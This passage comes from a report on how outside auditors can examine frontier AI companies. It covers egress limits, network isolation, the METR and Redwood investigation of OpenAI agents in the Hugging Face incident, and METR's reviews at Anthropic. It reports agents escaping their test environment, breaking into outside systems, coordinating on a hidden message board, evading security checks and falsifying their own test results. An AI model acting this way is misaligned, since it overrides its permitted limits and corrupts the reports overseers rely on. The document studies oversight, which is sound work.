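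The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic's experience is some evidence that a frontier company can operate with them. But outsiders don't know the size of Anthropic's cap, the exceptions to it or how much it disrupts its researchers' work, so they cannot tell which group was closer to the truth. In May 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce the exceptions to its controls in general.

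### Small outputs and what they can reveal

An egress limit does little to protect small amounts of data, including users' private information in logs. In the hypothetical example, a million tokens of users' conversations would take 36 seconds to leave at the lower rate, and one person's name and medical diagnosis would take about a thousandth of a second. A cap that makes remote white-box work impossible will therefore barely slow an auditor who reads logs.

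The developer's technical secrets can also be short enough to pass on in a conversation or read off a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The study's main remedy is to divide up information so that fewer people know the whole. That is hard to combine with a thorough audit, because the auditor needs to understand how the parts fit together.

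Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes gaps in the monitoring of its internal AI agents. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, the company left the specific weaknesses out of the public version so that they wouldn't appear in search engines or training data. An auditor's notes on these weaknesses might fill one page, which would be small enough to pass through any of the limits discussed here.

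Protecting material like this requires a person or program to check its contents. RAND's Level 3 includes manual checks on a sample of the data going in and out. Level 4, designed to stop most operations by state-backed attackers, adds a delay for review and moves the output limit into hardware so that an intruder who controls the software cannot change it.

A cap on the volume of outgoing data applies equally to damning and flattering results and requires no judgement, but it doesn't stop a secret small enough to fit under it. A reviewer who checks the content can recognise a secret but may miss it in a large file. If the reviewer works for the developer, the company sees the findings before they leave and could withhold embarrassing ones along with dangerous ones. An auditor would want to agree in advance on the grounds for blocking a result and on who settles disputes.

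Small outputs are easier to review. Even RAND's 400 kilobytes an hour is about 67,000 words of plain text, which would take one person more than four hours to read. A table of scores in an agreed format is much quicker to check, but it can still reveal information about individuals, as Tlaie and Farrell warn of published performance figures. Counting bytes does not measure that risk. A privacy budget, which caps what a series of results reveals about any one record, is designed to measure it.

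API rate limits differ from egress limits. An API rate limit caps the requests or tokens that one customer can use in a given period. It helps a company share out computing power and slows anyone collecting answers to train an imitation of the model. An egress limit caps how much data of any kind can leave a protected environment. RAND lists the two as separate measures, with a cap on queries per user alongside restrictions on access to weights. The low request limits that Charnock and colleagues complain about are API rate limits. Raising them would let an evaluator ask more questions, but it would not help an auditor who needs activations, because an ordinary API does not return them.

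### Tighter isolation in 2026

Anthropic kept egress limits after rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company now describes its main controls in Risk Reports and its plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The February Risk Report lists egress limits first among ten notable controls on weight security, and the August report still includes them. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten controls in August without identifying which six, so readers of the public version cannot tell whether the egress limits have a known gap.

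Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company's computing clusters now also block all outgoing traffic by default. This is stricter than a rate limit, which slows an existing connection, because staff must approve a connection before any data can leave through it. A remote auditor would presumably need such an approval even to receive a small file of scores.

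Anthropic also asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, in a test environment that connects only to the model's API. The request follows incidents Anthropic reported in July, in which Claude models taking part in cybersecurity tests reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party test environment and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The restriction protects other people's computers from the model, so it applies even when the evaluator has only black-box access and the weights are never at risk.

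OpenAI tightened its isolation for a similar reason. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Network barriers cut the whole training cluster off from the internet, and the models run inside virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* adds that the models practise on stored copies of web pages, and that the rule will last until better safeguards justify wider access.

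This policy goes further than an egress limit because it removes the internet connection altogether, but it applies only to training, since OpenAI still has to connect its released models to customers. An auditor could not log in over the internet to inspect a model during training, so OpenAI would have to bring the auditor, or the auditor's code, inside the barriers.

Anthropic is considering complete isolation for more of its work. In 2025 it described limits on outgoing data as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case these became necessary for weights. RAND reserves completely isolated networks for Level 5, which is meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND thought no company could yet reach that level, and it exempted models serving customers from isolation even at Level 5.

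Anthropic's roadmap shows how quickly its view of isolated networks changed. In May 2026, the company doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and was working in them to measure how much productivity it lost. It had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The roadmap does not include the productivity measurements, which would also be useful to auditors because they would face many of the same delays as Anthropic's researchers.

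## Reading agent logs inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack had ended, and disclosed its involvement two days later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

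The agents' transcripts were the fullest record of what they did, and OpenAI kept them on its own systems. At the end of July, it let three outside researchers read a selection in its San Francisco offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, and worked under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions they worked under.

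### What the researchers agreed to

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them or only tested them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
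7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The others resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. METR had also proposed asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. But the agreement excluded these three questions, as well as the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's own investigation.

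It also set a date range of 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read were from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI, agents were already leaving each other messages in May, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Both events fell outside the date range, and the researchers could not investigate them.

OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for six days in total. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms.

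### What OpenAI supplied

The amount of material and computing capacity grew with each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Limit on analysis, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

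Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, often over many millions of tokens. The 1.2 million message-board entries were shorter. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to share, and together the entries made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

The researchers could not query the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own staff could not use it either. That ruled out experiments such as rerunning the model with different instructions to see whether it would still attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, neither of which the researchers could do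 in this case.

They also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to ask for more data, and OpenAI's staff decided what to collect. But they spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, which helped them understand how the company had assembled the datasets.

### Testing whether the logs were complete

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search is more likely to find agents whose part in the attack is already obvious. On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader set of data, but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps clearly. OpenAI preferred that they go ahead without it, because collecting everything would take much longer.

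The researchers could measure the gaps in the transcripts because the message board was a second record of the same events. Each message had an author, so if the transcripts were complete, every message could be traced to a transcript. The share that can be traced is therefore an estimate of how complete the transcripts are.

During the second visit, they picked 100 messages at random, excluding file fragments, and had an AI agent search for their authors in the transcripts OpenAI had selected as relevant. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found authors for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, drawn from a random sample of 2,000, and traced 25 per cent of them. Because any search misses some matches, the true share was probably a little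 higher, at roughly 30 per cent. The selected transcripts therefore left out most of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then invited the researchers back to examine a larger set, which it had selected by a simple rule that they knew. The set contained every ExploitGym transcript from the two models involved, dated 7 to 13 July, that mentioned the message board's location. There were 1,196, some of which the team already had. The researchers repeated their test as follows:

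1. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, again leaving out files.
2. For each message, an AI agent searched all the transcripts for the exact action that had written it.
3. If the search failed, the agent tried other approaches.
4. If it still could not find the action, it looked for evidence of who the author was, such as a name or the subject of the message.

The agent found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the likely author but not the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a restart had wiped part of the record. It could not trace the one remaining message.

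Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90 per cent of it, because many have pieces missing. Both figures are uncertain because the sample was only 100. The standard 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 95 to almost 100 per cent for the first and 86 to 97 per cent for the second. Even the lower bound of 86 per cent is far above 30 per cent.

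The larger set also let the researchers read the reasoning behind individual messages and reconstruct projects that involved hundreds of agents. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test would score them rather than to steal its answers. They also discovered that agents had falsified some of the results in their own transcripts, which the team had missed on earlier visits.

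### What rested on OpenAI's word

Tracing messages works only if the copy of the message board is complete. If someone had deleted a set of messages together with their authors' transcripts, tracing would not have revealed the deletion. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they relied on OpenAI for the copy and for several other facts.

| What OpenAI told the researchers | What they could check |
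|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | They noticed no evidence of redaction |
| It copied the board on 20 July | The entries have dates up to 19 July |
| The board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal service | This fitted what they saw, but they did not examine it carefully |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account agree that the agents lost access then |
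| A model first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June | Nothing, because the question was out of scope |

The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified results. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the message board, the agents probably had enough control over OpenAI's systems to edit it too. The researchers think the agents are unlikely to have changed it much.

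The transcripts also did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct this. The researchers estimated the times by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. They also compared 20 of their times with exact ones from OpenAI, so this check too depended partly on the company.

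Some of the evidence was on the public internet, where outsiders could find it without OpenAI's help. DT Next's *How OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that engineers at Parse, a start-up, and other researchers later found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created between 9 and 13 July. When agents get out of a company's network, outsiders can use traces like these to check the company's logs.

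### More text than three people could read

The researchers could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, do most of the reading. OpenAI's limit on the number of tokens they could process per minute then restricted how much they could cover in a visit.

OpenAI redacted some details of the transcripts' length, so this estimate uses a hypothetical average of 5 million tokens. The full set would then contain 6.5 billion tokens. One person working full time and reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years to read it. A model would need 2.7 hours to read it once at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, or 16 minutes at 400 million.

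The team ran 12 searches over the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. With the hypothetical average, all 12 would take about 32 hours at the original limit, which is two-thirds of a two-day visit, and just over three hours at the final limit. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of credits in six days. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost, and few independent auditors could pay it themselves for a single incident.

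OpenAI also had to provide a version of the model without its filters against misuse for hacking. The filters had initially interfered with the analysis, and the researchers describe access to this version as crucial. An auditor who depends on the company's own AI model needs this kind of cooperation as well as access to the logs.

The researchers' AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Even with higher limits, the team had no time to take in much of what the searches found about large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report syndicated in The Indian Express, Cotra said they stayed in the offices until ten each night. They learned some of the most important facts about how the agents under investigation organised themselves only on the last day.

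The AI agents' analysis was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but short excerpts made little sense without context, and they had to accept much of the analysis on trust. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

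GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second AI agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

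The researchers analysed the logs with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been less closely related to the agents, but using one would normally mean sending OpenAI's confidential logs to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines could have avoided both problems, though its analysis might have been weaker.

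Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a test of whether people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI, and thinks the idea fell short. The errors partly support that view. But the researchers also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### What the researchers could publish

The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. After the first visit, OpenAI sent them their draft and some supporting material so that they could keep writing elsewhere, but they could not recheck the transcripts there, which left gaps in the report. In one story, an agent seems about to sacrifice its own chance of passing the test to help the others, but the researchers added the story after leaving and could not confirm that the agent did so. Their list of early searches is also incomplete because they no longer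 remember some of them.

The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased others, marking paraphrases with one kind of bracket and words whose meaning they were unsure of with another. They left out at least one passage because even a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than they had. The agents wrote in a compressed style full of private jargon, so readers can't check the researchers' interpretation without the original words.

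OpenAI also redacted details of how it had trained and used the main model, and some of the researchers' methods. As a separate check on completeness, the researchers estimated how much of the agents' activity had been lost in restarts. They calculated 7.5 per cent, thought this was too high, and settled on 3 to 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted their reasons for lowering the estimate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the change was justified.

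The agreement let the researchers warn readers about serious omissions. The report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it, they could have said so there. They lacked this freedom in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring that overlapped with the investigation, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

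OpenAI's influence on the wording is harder for readers to detect. The company commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone as well as on confidential details, and the researchers made changes in response. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the researchers stand by their substantive conclusions.

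### A precedent and its critics

In a statement quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. METR had some grounds for saying so, because OpenAI brought the researchers in while its own investigation was still under way, and its staff answered their questions at a busy time. OpenAI also supplied a better selection of transcripts after a test showed that its first was inadequate and the company confirmed the result.

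Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the terms. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where one of the investigators works, told the New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect.

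Shlegeris's objection is hard to answer, because the researchers could not have learned what happened the following week from more transcripts of the agreed week. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own technical report for the events of 13 to 19 July. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, and says that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis. The two reports came out on the same day, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's in advance and did not check its claims.

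The dispute resumed in November, when OpenAI announced further assessments by METR and three other organisations. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited the six days and the heavy use of AI analysis as reasons for doubt, and argued that the new assessors would not get the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's new assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation and the New York Times have both sued OpenAI, as their articles disclose.

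## METR's eleven-week review inside Anthropic

On 12 August 2026, four days before the last visit to OpenAI ended, METR began a much longer review at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly. The review ended on 29 October, and METR published the results a week later as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

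According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working on the review. Over eleven weeks, that staffing comes to about 140 working days, compared with a total of 18 for the three researchers at OpenAI. METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

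Anthropic gave METR figures on the main training stages and the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of the acceleration, and forecasts for future models. METR calls this access unprecedented. The scores included three unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that Anthropic's staff used other codenames. Model 4 finished training in September or October, so data copied out at the start of the review would not have included it.

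The review relied mainly on outside-the-box access. METR studied records and questioned staff to learn about Anthropic's research, and did not need to inspect a model's weights. The access had limits, though 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic shared more than METR had expected. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) In October, Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic still withheld customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

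METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

### Evidence that stayed inside

Anthropic, like OpenAI, could redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

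METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, but METR states that the table and notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Commentators have identified three of the main gaps. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the analysis of possible bottlenecks as another gap. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The table below compares these gaps with what METR published on the same questions.

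| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Since October 2025, benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5–2.8) | Some detail of the estimates |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | A guess of about 80 per cent, results of interviews and staff polls, and confidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent |
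| Will anything soon slow progress? | No evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months | The analysis of the bottlenecks |

Readers can examine the first answer most closely. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the score rises 1.9 times as fast as before, a year brings about 23 months of progress at the old rate (12 × 1.9). The confidence interval runs from 18 to 34 months.

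But the result depends on how the analyst handles the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR's estimate also included newer, unreleased models, which made it higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. METR was allowed to discuss the unreleased models' scores, but outsiders have to trust those scores because they cannot test the models themselves.

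The second answer is much harder to check. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. To judge whether that is plausible, a reader would want to see the reasoning, but most of it is missing.

Some of the evidence that METR could publish was weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because employees had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Readers who see only the published evidence may give the polls more weight than METR did.

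METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is still not confident in its answer. This is a good argument for long reviews with deep access. It also means readers, who have almost none of that information, can't tell whether more detail would change the answer again.

METR acknowledges that the redactions prevent the public from weighing the withheld evidence, comparing it with evidence from elsewhere or drawing its own conclusions. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. In METR's terms, the report does not achieve transparency on evidence, and readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The central estimate is the view of most of METR's team, but some members disagreed, and another group with the same material might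 have reached a different answer.

METR's earlier redactions had mattered much less to readers. In 2025 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the evaluation omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

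### Two versions of the August risk report

On 5 November METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines what Anthropic had written in August about the speed of its research. The review shows how an auditor with inside access can correct a company's public account. Anthropic had given METR both the public and private versions of the Risk Report.

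Anthropic had set itself a threshold, described by 80,000 Hours as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, so it mattered in practice whether the speed-up was above or below a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that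 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and that the company thought it might already have crossed it. The difference of 0.03 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a post that thezvi quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

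No test of Claude could have revealed this omission, because it concerned what Anthropic believed. METR needed the private text and permission to discuss it. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison, which relied on a non-public document, but evidently let METR publish it. The correction came late, leaving the public with only Anthropic's more confident wording for nearly 12 weeks. On 14 August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the August report's claim that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two.

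METR had been reading Anthropic's unpublished text for about a year. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 it showed METR five passages it had cut from a public report on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic added a confidential supplement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the supplement's contents, which included an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the questions from a staff survey.

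In that review, METR (2026) also found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, how Anthropic framed it and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. Outsiders can follow these objections without seeing each survey response, but they would need the underlying evidence to assess METR's November estimate of AI's contribution.

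### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Faster progress elsewhere, he argued, would worsen the risks that concern METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

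The safety argument is reasonable for some of the evidence, and it is stronger for methods than for measurements. If Anthropic has found a particularly effective way to use AI in research, a detailed description could help a less careful company copy it, and METR's report would then add to the danger it was meant to measure. Competitors would learn from a growth rate only that faster progress is possible, which they already knew from METR's main conclusion. An analysis of bottlenecks might help them more if it revealed how Anthropic had overcome one.

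McCandlish's two reasons also support the same redactions, because a competitor that could use the information to speed up dangerous research could use it to win customers too. Outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for commercial advantage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it another reason to guard information that competitors could use. METR knows what Anthropic removed, but in its published statement it quotes only a general reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

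McCandlish also pointed out that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and METR confirms that it could share the broadest ones freely. This protects readers from a company that wants to suppress an unwelcome verdict, but it doesn't help them find an evaluator's honest mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which covers its wider plans for outside evaluation, proposed that evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about information too sensitive for the company to publish itself, such as compute and training information. Much of METR's work depended on such information, so the evidence was always likely to be harder to publish than the conclusions.

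Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing anything more by letting a second organisation examine the unredacted evidence on its premises and state whether it agreed with METR. McCandlish's objection to giving competitors a roadmap would not rule this out, though each additional organisation adds a risk of a leak. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

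### From silent exit to declared redactions

METR had accepted different terms earlier in the year, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought it plausible that agents could start small rogue deployments, but not that they could make these highly robust against attempts to shut them down.

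Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought, along with confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The table compares these publication terms with those of the later Anthropic assessment.

| | Four companies, February–March | Anthropic, August–October |
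|---|---|---|
| What a company could redact | Any non-public information about itself, which it could also ask METR to make anonymous | Any non-public information |
| What METR disclosed about redactions | Only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | That Anthropic had made redactions, and which important evidence they affected |
| Effect on the published evidence | No important redactions except where the report notes them | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

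None of the four companies had the right to approve the final industry-wide report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

But any company could leave silently before it had approved the use of its non-public information. A fifth company could have joined, seen an unfavourable private report and withdrawn without readers finding out. An assessment published on these terms may therefore make the industry look better than METR found it to be. Some supporting details were also removed without a note, because METR did not consider them important enough to its conclusions.

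METR depends on good relations with the companies. This influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions, and it also affected the report on OpenAI's agents. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. METR is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but donors cannot give it access to a company's internal data.

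METR set out its approach to transparency on 14 October 2026, two weeks before it finished its review at Anthropic. According to CNA, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The November assessment met much of this standard. METR published it within a week of finishing, began with a statement about the redactions, and described the important ones. Readers could therefore see how much was missing, which was not always possible with the report on four companies.

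Although redactions had to be declared, Anthropic could still remove anything that was not already public. The terms for METR's embedded staff are stricter on paper. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted material.

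## The plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR's staff have desks at Anthropic because of a promise that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in an essay on 12 September 2026. He urged AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Outsiders would need a way to check that a company was slowing down, so Amodei proposed that frontier companies take in independent evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did.

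In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how the company monitored its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

### What the companies promised and what they set up

Amodei offered evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) quotes a pledge that evaluators could publish "key findings about risk levels, incidents, practices" and about their own access, without editorial control from Anthropic. The company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but could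 not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

No law required any of this. Ough thinks the plan might last because it could help the companies avoid legislation, but points out that OpenAI announced a safety unit called Superalignment in 2023 and dissolved it within a year.

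Anthropic was the first company to act on the plan, and by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. NDTV describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the third tier, which adds employee-like access.

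OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines what each will examine. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

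| Host | Evaluator | Staff and time | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
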